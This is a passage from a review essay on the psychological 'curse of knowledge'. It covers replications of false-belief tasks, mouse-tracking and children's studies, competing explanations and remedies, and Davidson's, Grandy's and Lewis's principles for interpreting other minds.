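The seven experiments had 3,074 participants in total, some students at the University of Illinois and others online workers in the United States. Four used the original materials unchanged or changed only the order of the containers. The table gives the average chance (in per cent) participants assigned to the red container.

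| Experiment | Did not know where the violin was | Knew it was in the red container | Knew it was in the purple container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 23 | 34 | 19 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 28.9 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| 6 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 22.1 | 16.3 |

Knowing that the violin was in the red container significantly raised that container's rating only in Experiments 2 and 7, though the increase in Experiment 5 narrowly missed significance. In Experiment 1, people who knew gave it a slightly lower rating than people who did not. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt pooled all seven experiments and estimated the knowledge effect at d = 0.20 and the plausibility effect at d = 0.24. Weighted by group size, the averages in the table come to 25.7% for people who knew and 21.0% for people who did not,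 a difference of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original study.

The pooled difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt call their results a failure to replicate because the original study was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. With about 50 people per condition, its power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, was roughly 17% for an effect of 0.20 and 22% for one of 0.24. By the standard they adopted, a study with less than 33% power could not have detected the effect in any meaningful sense. A replication that finds such a small effect therefore does not support the original claim, even if the effect is real.

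Low power also helps explain why the original estimate was so high. In groups of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if d is about 0.39 or more. If the true effect is 0.20, a study that small can get a significant result only by overestimating the effect at least about twofold. A study would need 394 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

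Experiment 7 is the best single piece of evidence that some effect exists. It had 917 participants and varied the containers' positions, whereas participants in the original study always rated the red container first. People who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 22.1%, compared with 16.5% from those who did not know where the violin was and 16.3% from those who knew it was in the purple one. This is the pattern Birch and Bloom predicted, at about half the strength, with a w of about 0.07.

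Student projects have produced similar results. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, analysed answers from 374 college students, nearly all of those he had recruited online. Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating from 20.5% to 24.0%, but the difference was not significant. The report gives d as 0.09, but this was calculated by comparing overlapping groups. Its averages and spreads imply a d of about 0.19, almost exactly the pooled estimate from the seven experiments.

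Abutto also describes two earlier attempts, by Bridgers with 225 participants and by Borchers with 73, neither of which found a significant effect. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in the atlas of replications cited earlier, records another failed replication from Boyce and colleagues' 2023 review of eleven years of student replication projects. This replication may be one of the attempts Abutto describes, so it should not count as independent evidence. None of the three projects with published numbers had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably, and their failures are what one would expect if the effect is real but small.

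### Whether the remaining difference is a bias

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the small remaining difference measures egocentrism, the tendency to treat one's own view as other people's. In Experiment 2, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one 30.7%, compared with 22.2% in the ignorance condition, although their knowledge gave them no reason to favour it. The pattern reversed in Experiment 6, where people who knew about the purple container gave the red one 22.1%, compared with 28.2% in the ignorance condition. Ratings of the red container therefore depend on something besides knowing that the violin is inside it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two conflicting locations in mind may interfere with people's answers, or that mentioning a specific second location may make them attend more closely to what Vicki knows.

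If private information draws people away from the right answer, the blue container's rating should fall as the red one's rises, as happened in the original study. Across the seven experiments, however, it did not reliably fall. In Abutto's data, it rose from 59.5% in the ignorance condition to 65.7% among people who knew that the violin was in the red container, while the combined rating for the green and purple containers fell from 20.0% to 10.4%.

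Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, found the same pattern with a different story. Paul buys a ball for his children and puts it in a blue box. While he is away, the children move the ball and rearrange the boxes, so that a red box stands where the blue one was. In Experiment 4, with 380 participants, people who knew that the ball was in the red box gave that box 18.7%, which was not significantly different from the 16.4% given by people who knew only that the ball had moved. But the less informed group gave 20.3% to the black and white boxes, which had no connection with the ball, while the informed group gave them 10.2%. Experiment 5, with 172 new participants, produced similar figures for these boxes, 20.7% and 8.5%.

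Samuel calls this a curse of uncertainty. Paul does not know that the ball has moved, but participants who do not know where it is seem to expect him to search as if he shared their doubt. Samuel also considers a less egocentric explanation, that uncertainty makes people think longer about the story and imagine more ways Paul might behave. Whatever the reason, participants who give some of their percentage points to irrelevant boxes have fewer left for the red and blue ones. Participants who know where the ball is can therefore rate the red box higher than uncertain participants do without being biased towards it.

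A rough way to allow for this is to ignore the irrelevant containers and calculate the red container's share of the probability people gave to red and blue together. In Birch and Bloom's study, knowing the location raised that share from 24% to 37%. In Abutto's, it rose only from 26% to 27%. In Samuel's Experiment 4 it stayed at 21%, and in his Experiment 5 it rose from 20% to 22%. In Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's seventh experiment, it rose from about 19% to 25%. Scattered answers can therefore explain most of the difference in some studies, but not in the largest one.

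The ignorance condition is also flawed as a baseline because its participants know something Vicki does not, that the violin has moved. A better baseline would be people who know only what Vicki can see on her return. Experiment 2 of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt included such a group, who read that Denise had rearranged the containers, with no mention of the violin. They gave the red container 28.6%. People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave it 33.4%. The difference was not significant, and it puts w at about 0.07, the same value as in Experiment 7.

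Several other studies support the original finding. Samuel lists positive results from Converse and colleagues (2008), Debska and Komorowska (2013) and Sassenrath and colleagues (2013), all with fewer than 100 participants. Farrar and Ostojić (2018) found the effect in experiments with 281 and 742 people, but had mixed results in a third with 279. When Samuel reanalysed their data, people who did not know the object's location had again given more to the irrelevant containers in all three experiments, so the problem with the baseline affects some of the supporting evidence too.

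He suggests that the effect may depend on how the task is presented. Most studies ask about the red container first and show the owner standing near it, which could draw attention to it. People may also think that a sister who hides a violin is being mischievous. Question order cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt varied it in Experiment 7 and still found the effect.

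### Measuring the bias in centimetres

Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff, in *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, used a different graded measure. They filled a box about a metre and a half long with Styrofoam pieces and told participants stories about people who hid things in it. In one, Judy's father buries a flower, and while he fetches a shovel, Judy moves the flower to another spot. Participants then searched a *Where's Waldo?* book for 20 or 45 seconds, so that they could not keep looking at the right place, and pointed to where the father would look. The box had no marked hiding places, so an answer could be wrong by any distance.

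Both experiments were published in 2013. In the second, the two hiding places were 36 centimetres apart, and the 19 adults analysed pointed an average of 8.9 centimetres too far towards the object's real location. When asked only where the father had put the object before leaving, they were off by 0.7 centimetres. Subtracting this memory error gives a w of about 0.23, higher than in the violin task. But the first experiment found no reliable bias in adults when the hiding places were only 15 centimetres apart.

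Later research has made the sandbox result less convincing. Samuel and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the task may not be sensitive enough to produce consistent effects in young adults. In *Egocentric bias across mental and non-mental representations in the Sandbox Task* (2018), they also asked whether the errors had anything to do with minds. According to *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?*, people showed as much bias when they said where an inaccurate film would show the object as when they said where a mistaken person would look. A film has no beliefs, so the difficulty may lie in describing anything that conflicts with what one knows to be true. The same paper reports that a further replication, using a modified task, also found no egocentric bias.

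O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, raise a problem with the memory question, which is easier than the question about the father's search. People can answer the memory question by remembering where the object was. To predict the father's search, they also have to remember whether he saw the move and then draw a conclusion, so more people may get that question wrong. In data that Bernstein published in 2021, adults' answers clustered around the two hiding places, as one would expect if some people gave the right answer and others the wrong one. When O'Connor and colleagues removed participants who had been wrong by 14 inches or more, the bias among adults under 65 shrank to 0.46 inches (1.2 centimetres) and was no longer significant. Sommerville and colleagues had looked for such clusters in their own belief trials and found none, but with only 19 adults they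 could easily have missed them.

*False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age* found more bias on the sandbox task in older adults than in younger ones, but no significant change during the preschool years, when performance on the classic task improves sharply. If the two tasks measured the same ability, bias on the sandbox task should have fallen during those years.

### Tracking the answer as people give it

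O'Connor and colleagues looked for the bias in how adults moved a computer mouse. Earlier studies had found that adults take longer to report a false belief than to report a true one or say where an object really is. This is weak evidence for a bias, because people are also slow to answer questions about true beliefs, and they are slower to say where the object is after a story involving a false belief. A bias towards one's own knowledge should make reporting a false belief harder than these two effects alone would.

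In the first experiment, 76 people watched videos in which a man moved a set of keys from one coloured cup to another. A woman either saw him do it or was out of the room. Participants then answered where the keys were, or where she thought they were, by moving the cursor to "red" or "blue" in the top corners of the screen. They had to start moving before they were sure of the answer, so that any attraction to the wrong one would bend the cursor's path. People made more errors on belief questions and after videos in which the woman's belief was false, but combining the two added no curve, delay or errors beyond the separate effects of each. Two follow-up experiments tested whether the timing of events or a special effort to track the woman's belief had hidden a bias, and found no bias.

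This is good evidence against a strong, automatic pull towards one's own knowledge, but weaker evidence against a small one. O'Connor and colleagues chose a sample size that gave the first experiment at least 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, more than twice the pooled estimate from the violin task. Their statistical comparison of the two hypotheses favoured no bias, but the task made the right answer unusually clear, with two cups and one person who had plainly seen or missed the move.

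### What children's mistakes measure

Even if knowledge distorts adults' answers only slightly, it may explain much of what young children get wrong. Ghrear and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 with 230 children aged three to six. The experimenter acted out four stories with stick figures and four coloured boxes. In each story, one character hid an object and left, and another moved it. In two stories, the experimenter told the child which box the object was now in, as in the classic task. In the other two, the child learned only that it was in one of the other boxes.

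Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly when they knew where the object was, and 58% when they did not. Guessing among the four boxes would have given them about the same chance as the lower figure. The older groups scored between 50% and 60% in both conditions. When children who knew the location answered incorrectly, they chose the box that held the object 80% of the time, so they were not guessing at random. Ghrear and colleagues conclude that the classic task measures the curse of knowledge as well as an understanding of false beliefs, and that children improve between ages three and five mostly because the curse weakens.

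Other psychologists think three-year-olds fail because they do not yet understand that a mind can misrepresent the world, a position Ghrear and colleagues call the "Fundamental Change" view. On this view, a child who points to the object's real location cannot estimate Sally's belief at all, because the child has no concept of a belief that could differ from reality. The child is therefore not overestimating what Sally knows.

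The new results count against that view without refuting it. A child who does not know where the object is isn't drawn to the most tempting wrong answer, the object's real location. The box where Sally put it is then the only one the child connects with both Sally and the object, so the child could choose it without thinking about her belief. To rule this out, an experiment would need to show that children stop choosing the original box when Sally sees the move or learns of it. Children's scores also depend on the design. In a 2016 study by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon, children aged two and a half passed when they did not know the object's location and had practised answering. In a different task, used by Call and Tomasello in 1999, even four-year-olds struggled to pass when they did not know the location.

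The older children's scores are puzzling on either account, because five- and six-year-olds gave the right answer only 50% to 60% of the time, whether or not they knew where the object was. Ghrear and colleagues point out that a lucky guess is less likely with four boxes than with two. That makes the scores less surprising, but it was still a group that often answered wrongly that the three-year-olds matched.

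### How large the effect is in adults

The violin task supports an effect of about d = 0.2 in adults, or roughly five percentage points on the probability they give to Vicki looking where the violin really is. This is a bias weight of about 0.06 or 0.07. The true effect could be smaller, because part of the difference may come from how people in the ignorance condition spread their answers. The original estimate of 11 points is too high to serve as the human standard when comparing a language model such as GPT-5 with people on this story.

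Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also suggest that effects this small may not matter in everyday life. That may be true of situations like Vicki's, where the interpreter knows exactly what the other person saw and can infer her belief from the story. The traders could not infer the forecasters' views from a company report, and their bias was several times as large.

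## Why knowing more distorts judgements of others

A good explanation of the curse of knowledge should account for the large bias in the traders' guesses and the small bias among people reading about Vicki. Psychologists have suggested that people start from their own view and stop adjusting too soon, that they fail to suppress what they know, or that they assume whatever comes easily to mind is widely known. More recent work suggests that learning something removes the clues people would use to judge how hard it is for others.

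### Starting from one's own view

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a rule of thumb called anchoring and adjustment, in which people estimate an unknown number by starting from one they know and adjusting it until the answer seems reasonable. For example, people who don't know when George Washington was first elected president can start from 1776 and move to a later year. Thirty years later, Epley, Keysar and colleagues argued in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people judge other minds in the same way. They start from their own view and adjust it in steps until it could plausibly be the other person's. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they usually stop too close to their own view.

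In the first of their five experiments, 70 students read stories about a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one message, Tom says that his friend must see a certain comedian "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but the friend couldn't know which. One group judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). Their answers averaged 0.61 when things had gone badly in the story and −0.52 when they had gone well. Another group predicted what the friend would think, and their answers averaged 0.34 and −0.27, respectively.

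The friend hears the same message whichever story is true, so an unbiased prediction would be the same after either story. The predictions differed by 0.61, compared with 1.13 for the students' own readings, which gives a bias weight w of about 0.54. This is close to the figure for the traders' individual guesses.

The second experiment tested whether adjustment takes time. Half of 96 students had three seconds to decide whether the listener would hear sarcasm, and the rest were encouraged to take their time. Hurried students answered yes 66% of the time after a bad event and 28% after a good one. Unhurried students answered yes 50% and 45% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to say that the listener would disagree with their own reading (1,013 milliseconds on average) than that he would agree (820 milliseconds).

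To find out where adjustment stops, Epley and colleagues asked some students what percentage of people would take an email from Tom as sincere, and asked others for the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After a bad event, the first group's estimates averaged 61%, near the bottom of the second group's plausible range of 59% to 73%. After a good event, they averaged 78%, at the top of a range of 64% to 78%. Both averages were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students knew. If people mixed their own view with the other person's in fixed proportions, their estimates should have been nearer the middle. The bias weight w therefore describes where an estimate ends up, but people may not reach it by weighing the two views.

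However, the ranges and the single answers came from different students, and time pressure affected the two groups differently. After a bad event, hurried students' single answers fell to 44%, well below the range that other hurried students considered plausible. Epley and colleagues inferred that people use a different mental process to produce a range. If so, the range is a less reliable guide to where someone searching for a single answer would stop.

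Anchoring is also hard to reconcile with several results from simpler tasks. If people start from their own view, some trace of it should appear while they are answering, but O’Connor and colleagues found no trace of it in the path of the mouse cursor. Samuel suggested that egocentric errors may be more likely when people deliberate about something uncertain, but if people anchor, more thought should reduce these errors. Epley and colleagues expected people to anchor mainly when their own view comes easily to mind and they have to infer the other person's. This could explain why the traders showed more bias than people reading about Vicki. But the traders had time to think and made three guesses about each company, so hurry cannot explain their errors.

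The bias may also work in only one direction. In *Children Are Cursed*, published in 2003, Birch and Bloom asked children aged three to five what another person would know. The children misjudged the other person only when they knew more than that person did. If they had simply started from their own state of mind, they should also have underestimated people who knew more than they did.

### The director task

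Epley and colleagues also cited evidence from the director task. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, used it to argue that adults often fail to use their understanding of other minds when they interpret what people say. A participant and a "director", who was secretly working with the experimenters, sat on opposite sides of a grid of everyday objects. The director told the participant which objects to move, but could not see into some of the squares. In one case the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, but one of the hidden squares held a roll of sticky tape. The director could not have meant the roll, because she did not know it was there.

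Participants nevertheless tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% of them did so at least once in four opportunities. When the hidden object did not fit the instruction, nobody tried to move it. Hawkins and Goodman (2016) give these figures in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, but dispute what they mean. Earlier critics noticed that the hidden object was often the better match for the director's words. For example, "tape" suggests a roll of sticky tape more readily than a cassette. Hawkins and Goodman added that a speaker who knows some objects are hidden from her will usually describe what she wants with extra care. A listener who expects such care may therefore take the object that best fits the description without checking whether the speaker can see it.

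They tested this online with pairs of ordinary participants. In the 14 pairs whose directors had to send the original instructions, listeners chose the hidden object in 43% of the critical cases. In another 28 pairs, directors could use their own words, and the rate was 24%. Most of these pairs' errors involved two hairbrushes and two erasers, which the directors often failed to distinguish in their descriptions. Without those items, the rate was 10%. Twenty judges confirmed that the original wording fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own wording fitted the intended object much better.

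This suggests that such misunderstandings happen less often in ordinary conversation than in the original experiment. It is weaker evidence that listeners were thinking about the director's mind, because a listener who ignored what the director could see would also make fewer mistakes on hearing "cassette" instead of "tape".

Rubio-Fernández (2016) raised a different objection in *The director task*, arguing that people can do well on the task without thinking about the director. She had 21 pairs of students play on separate screens, each showing four squares. The follower saw an object in a grey square and believed the director's grey square was empty. In the second half of the game, the program secretly showed the director that object too. The director might then ask for "the orange fish", although the follower thought the director could see only one fish and so had no reason to mention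 its colour.

Sixteen of the 21 followers came to suspect that the director could see into the grey square. To suspect this, they must have paid attention to the hidden object and considered what the director knew. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey square. The usual scoring counts attention to a hidden object as a failure, so those four would look like the best perspective-takers. Rubio-Fernández also argued that the task requires people to set aside a sound assumption, that speakers know about more than they can currently see. In the terms used earlier, listeners have to treat p as zero.

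The director task also doesn't measure people's considered judgements of what someone else knows. Hawkins and Goodman's participants had passed a quiz showing that they understood which squares only the listener could see, and many still chose the wrong object. O'Connor and colleagues distinguish failing to use one's knowledge of another person's view from being biased when deliberately working out that view. The traders and Fischhoff's students made the second kind of error, about which the director task provides little evidence.

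### Failing to suppress what one knows

Another explanation is that private information stays active in the mind and people have to hold it back. O'Connor and colleagues describe a version of this idea by Alan Leslie and others, in which an innate mental system automatically produces a set of beliefs the other person might hold. The set includes the interpreter's own belief, which the interpreter must suppress whenever the other person is mistaken. If so, the bias should be strongest in people with poor inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a ready response) and in people whose attention is occupied.

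Some evidence for this comes from the director task. Rubio-Fernández cites a 2010 study by Shuhong Lin, Keysar and Epley showing that performance depends on how much attention people have available. But she points out that the task may be demanding for reasons unrelated to other minds.

A direct test does not support inhibitory control as an explanation for this bias. In *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning from Preschool to Old Age*, Bernstein (2021) tested 708 people aged 3 to 98 and found that their inhibitory control was unrelated to either of two measures of bias towards what they knew. To measure inhibitory control, Bernstein had the youngest children say "day" when they saw a picture of the moon and "night" when they saw the sun. Everyone aged six or over had to name the colour in which a word was printed, even when the word named a different colour.

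People may also be unable to suppress knowledge that has changed what they perceive. In another experiment by Epley and colleagues, 53 students heard part of a Queen song played backwards. Some had learned beforehand that some people hear the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana" in it. Of these students, 88% heard the words, while none of the others did. The informed students then estimated that roughly half of their uninformed classmates would hear the words too. Someone who tries to disregard the phrase still remembers hearing it clearly.

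### Mistaking familiarity for common knowledge

That clear memory suggests a third explanation. Fluency is the ease with which people perceive something or bring it to mind. It often depends on a person's own history, such as having met the information before, but people may mistake it for a sign that the information is easy or widely known. This mistake, called fluency misattribution, leads them to overestimate how many others know the information.

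The best evidence comes from Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), who found in *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge* that familiarity alone made people overestimate how many of their peers would know something, even when those people did not know it themselves. A failure to suppress the answer cannot explain this, because they did not know the answer. Some errors that look like the curse of knowledge therefore involve no private information and fall outside its definition.

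Fluency would also explain why the tappers in Newton's study expected listeners to name far more songs than they did. A tapper who has a melody in mind recognises the song easily and may attribute that ease to the taps. But a tapper who started from her own experience and adjusted too little would make the same prediction, so the results of this study, like those from Loewenstein and colleagues' video clips, don't distinguish fluency from anchoring.

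Fluency does not seem to explain every form of the bias, even within a single kind of task. In *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, Higham, Neil and Bernstein (2017) compared a design that relied on people's memory of their own earlier judgements with one that did not. The results from the memory design supported recollection, rather than fluency, as the explanation. The researchers concluded that qualitatively different mechanisms produce hindsight bias in the two designs.

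### Losing the clues to what is difficult

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, suggest that people who learn something lose useful evidence about those who have not. Before you learn the answer to a trivia question, how hard you find it is a fair guide to how others will do. After learning the answers to forty questions, you can answer the hard ones as readily as the easy ones, so you can no longer tell from your own performance which questions are hard.

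In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other participants would know each one without studying it. They repeated this twice with the same questions. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions to measure their difficulty, and success rates ranged from 2% to 89%. By the third round, the estimates were further above the true average success rate than in the first, and they matched the questions' relative difficulty less closely. Both changes were modest, at 0.28 and 0.34 standard deviations.

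Tullis and Feder then compared how much the students relied on their own success and speed with how useful those clues were. If the students were failing to suppress their own experience, they should have relied on it too much, and this excess should have grown as they learned. They did rely on it too much in the first round. By the third round, their experience had become a less useful clue, but their reliance on it had fallen even more. Their estimates had also become noisier. In later experiments, getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. Tullis and Feder concluded that the main problem is a lack of good clues about what others know.

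This explains well why experts can lose track of which parts of a subject are hard, but not as well why they overestimate how much others know, since someone without clues could just as easily guess too low. The test of suppression also measures only whether estimates rise and fall with a student's own performance from one question to the next. It would not detect whether a student who knows nearly all the answers raised every estimate by the same amount. Estimates rose overall, so some effect of this kind is possible.

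The findings suggest that a teacher may expect too much of her students and may also spend the lesson on the wrong topics, and that these are separate errors. The market experiments mostly measured the first. A single bias weight can describe how far estimates have moved on average, but not whether the interpreter can still tell hard questions from easy ones.

### One bias or several

If the curse of knowledge were a single trait, people who showed more of it in one task should show more of it in another. Bernstein's study tested this by giving the same people a hindsight bias task and the sandbox task described earlier. In the hindsight task, participants tried to identify toys hidden behind ten transparent sheets covered in black dots, as the experimenter removed the sheets one at a time. About half an hour later, they saw each toy first and then said when someone called Joe or Molly, who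 was just as clever but had never played the game, would recognise it.

Participants of every age expected Joe or Molly to recognise the toys sooner than they themselves had. Preschool children and older adults showed the most bias, and those aged 10 to 17 showed the least. Errors on the sandbox task changed little with age. Among the 664 people who completed both tasks, the correlation between the two biases was −0.004, and close to zero in every age group. Bernstein concluded that the biases are unrelated.

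The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small correlation between the scores, but the scores may be poor measures. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a test agree, was 0.86 for the hindsight items and only about 0.5 for the false-belief items. Each person's false-belief bias was the difference between two pairs of answers, which probably made it even less reliable. A score that varies largely by chance cannot correlate strongly with anything. O'Connor and colleagues reanalysed the same data and traced much of the adult sandbox bias to plain wrong answers, which is another reason to doubt the scores.

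Even a reliable correlation of zero would not prove that the two errors have different causes, because two tasks can use the same mental process while other demands, such as remembering a hiding place or making out a blurred shape, determine who does well on each. Experiments that changed the conditions are stronger evidence for several causes. Familiarity alone can raise people's estimates of what others know, hurry makes them assume that others will share their reading of a message, and learning makes them worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. No single account above explains all these results. The curse of knowledge is therefore best understood as an error with several possible causes, so a remedy that works in one task may fail in another.

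### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. Tullis and Feder cite a 1996 study by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell in which explicit warnings did not work, and a 2020 study by Debby Damen and colleagues in which instructions to focus on the other person's perspective did not help. Samuel tried a less direct method with his story about Paul and the ball, asking some participants which hand Paul had used to hold it so that they would imagine being in Paul's position. They were no better at predicting where he would look, and neither were people who spoke a second language well.

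The evidence on rewards is mixed. Tullis and Feder cite a 1995 study in which rewards and punishments failed to reduce the bias in accounting decisions. Rewards did reduce it in a taste test by Epley and colleagues. Students who knew which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The true figure was 50%. Students with no reward guessed 64.8% on average, while those competing for a $50 gift certificate guessed 54.4%. This experiment compared rewarded and unrewarded guesses, which Camerer and colleagues' did not. But 50% is also what tasters would score by guessing at random. Students who thought harder may therefore have reached it by working out the odds, which someone guessing a forecast of earnings per share could not do.

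More time removed most of the bias in the answering-machine experiment, and asking for a range may help too. When students gave ranges for Tom's emails, the midpoints differed by only 5 percentage points between good and bad events, whereas their single answers differed by 17. Under time pressure, the differences were about 6 points for the midpoints and 39 for the single answers. Epley and colleagues noted that adjusting further into the plausible range would make estimates more accurate. Someone who has to name both ends of a range must at least consider values far from their own view, but this experiment did not test whether giving a range first improves the single estimate.

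Practice can help when two people differ in what they see. Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, had students find a number from the viewpoint of a figure at the side of a screen and then press a button for its position. Students who began by answering from their own viewpoint were about 0.2 seconds faster from that viewpoint than from the figure's. Students who began with the figure's viewpoint showed no such advantage. The effect is temporary and concerns sight and hand movements. People have no comparable way to practise not knowing something they know, such as a company's earnings.

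Expertise does not prevent the curse of knowledge. Samuel, Cole and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds as evidence that people fail to recognise that others do not share their expertise. If Tullis and Feder are right that experts lack clues, the natural remedy is to give them data from novices, such as the percentage who answered each question correctly, so that experts no longer have to imagine what it is like not to know. But the data may help only with the questions they cover, since feedback on one company did not help the Chicago students with the next. Experts also have to accept the data, which Microsoft's developers were reluctant to do.

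## When it is reasonable to credit others with what one knows

Microsoft's developers overestimated what users knew, so when users could not manage a feature, the developers could explain it only as stupidity. Yet philosophers have argued that we cannot understand another person at all without assuming that they share much of our knowledge and good sense. If they are right, it is often reasonable to credit others with what we know, but hard to say when it stops being reasonable.

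### Davidson's principle of charity

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. His example is Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. An interpreter cannot tell what the sentence means without knowing what Kurt believes about the weather, and cannot tell what Kurt believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Davidson proposes assuming that Kurt is usually right. If he is, a sentence that he accepts in the rain and rejects in dry weather probably means that it is raining.

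This assumption is the *principle of charity*, which tells an interpreter to take others to be mostly right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. W. V. Quine had earlier offered it as advice to translators, because a translation that makes people say startlingly false things is probably a bad one. Davidson made it a condition of interpreting anyone. He argued that an interpreter who could find no way to make a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent would have no reason to think that it had beliefs. He later divided the principle into two strands, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. Correspondence requires the interpreter to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and coherence requires treating the speaker as largely rational.

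In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and uses the same method as ordinary interpreters. This interpreter would also find an ordinary speaker mostly right by his own standards. Because those standards are correct, Davidson concluded that most of the speaker's beliefs must be true.

### Does charity recommend the curse of knowledge?

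An interpreter who follows the principle of charity favours agreement between the speaker and himself. A better-informed interpreter knows facts that the speaker could not have learned, so favouring agreement seems to mean crediting the speaker with knowing those facts. Following the principle therefore seems to require the error that psychologists measure as the curse of knowledge.

Suppose Ruth leaves her keys on the kitchen table and goes out, and her brother puts them in a drawer. An interpreter who is still learning Ruth's language sees all this. Ruth comes back and says something, which the interpreter thinks, based on earlier conversations, means that her keys are on the table.

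Charity favours the interpretation on which Ruth is wrong about her keys. The interpreter could make her sentence true by deciding that the word he had translated as "table" means "drawer". But if he has heard her use the word for tables fifty times, the new translation would make those fifty sentences false, and charity applies to everything a speaker accepts. Davidson said in 1974 that the agreement he had in mind leaves room for errors that the interpreter can explain, and Ruth's absence explains this one. Ten years later, he wrote that the aim of interpretation is understanding, not agreement.

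The interpreter knows something that Ruth could not have learned, but he also knows that she was out when her brother moved the keys. If he expects her to go to the drawer, he is using what he knows about the keys and ignoring what he knows about her. He avoids this error by using all the information he has, so knowing more than Ruth does not force him into it.

The step from agreement to shared knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Charity requires only that most of Ruth's beliefs be true, but this step treats it as requiring her to believe most truths. Ruth may have a thousand beliefs about her kitchen, nearly all of them true, and still be unaware of many facts about it. If charity required speakers to believe most truths, the omniscient interpreter would have to regard every speaker as omniscient too, which Davidson plainly did not intend.

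This distinction settles cases of simple ignorance, but Ruth also has a false belief, and here the two strands of charity conflict. Correspondence slightly favours crediting her with the truth about the keys. But she wants her keys and is walking to the table, which would make no sense if she believed they were in the drawer. An interpreter who insists she knows where they are has to treat her as irrational, as the developers treated their users.

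Crediting Ruth with knowing the new location is an error only because she had no way of learning it. If her brother might have sent her a message, the interpreter would be right to allow some chance that she knows. In the story he sent no message, and the principle of charity gives the interpreter no reason to think she knows.

The principle of charity therefore does little to prevent the curse of knowledge, although it does not recommend it. An interpreter has to judge which errors he can explain, and his private information can distort that judgement. Microsoft's developers, for example, might have accepted Davidson's principle and still called the users dumb.

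### What one would believe in the other person's place

Richard Grandy wanted a principle that handled explicable errors directly. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), he imagined that Paul, who has just arrived at a party, says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden.

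An interpreter who only wanted Paul to be right would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy found this absurd, because Paul has no idea that anyone is there. It is far more natural to think he is saying something false about the man he can see. An interpreter who sought only agreement would wrongly use his own knowledge of the garden to interpret someone who lacks it.

Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in its place. Under this principle, the interpreter should understand another person so that the relations among that person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. Anyone who saw a clear drink in a martini glass might take it for a martini, so the interpreter would have made Paul's mistake too. Likewise, anyone who left keys on a table and heard nothing more about them would expect to find them there. Grandy's practical reason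 for the principle was that we predict what people will do largely by considering what we would do with their beliefs and desires, which works only if they resemble us in how they form beliefs and act on them.

The principle gives the right answer for Ruth and for Paul, but people may apply it badly. Daniel Dennett, quoted in Lander University's notes on charity, describes it as attributing to someone the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". People may suppose wrongly, as Fischhoff's students did when they guessed other students' answers, apparently by doing what the principle asks. This makes "put yourself in her place" less reliable advice than it sounds, but it does not refute Grandy, because his principle concerns which interpretation is best, not how reliably people find it.

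David Lewis gave a more exact version in 1974, in a paper also called "Radical Interpretation". He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. We should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe, which in our opinion is what we believe, or perhaps what we would have believed in his place. To allow for this difference in place, Lewis said there should be a single method of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs if applied to the evidence of our lives, and to roughly Karl's if applied to the evidence of his.

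Lewis's condition closely fits the definition of the no-bias answer. E(X|I₀) is the result of applying a shared forecasting method to the less-informed person's information, and E(X|I₁) is the result of applying it to the interpreter's. The interpreter should apply the shared method to the less-informed person's evidence instead of the interpreter's own. Disagreement that comes from different evidence then does not count against Karl's rationality or the interpretation.

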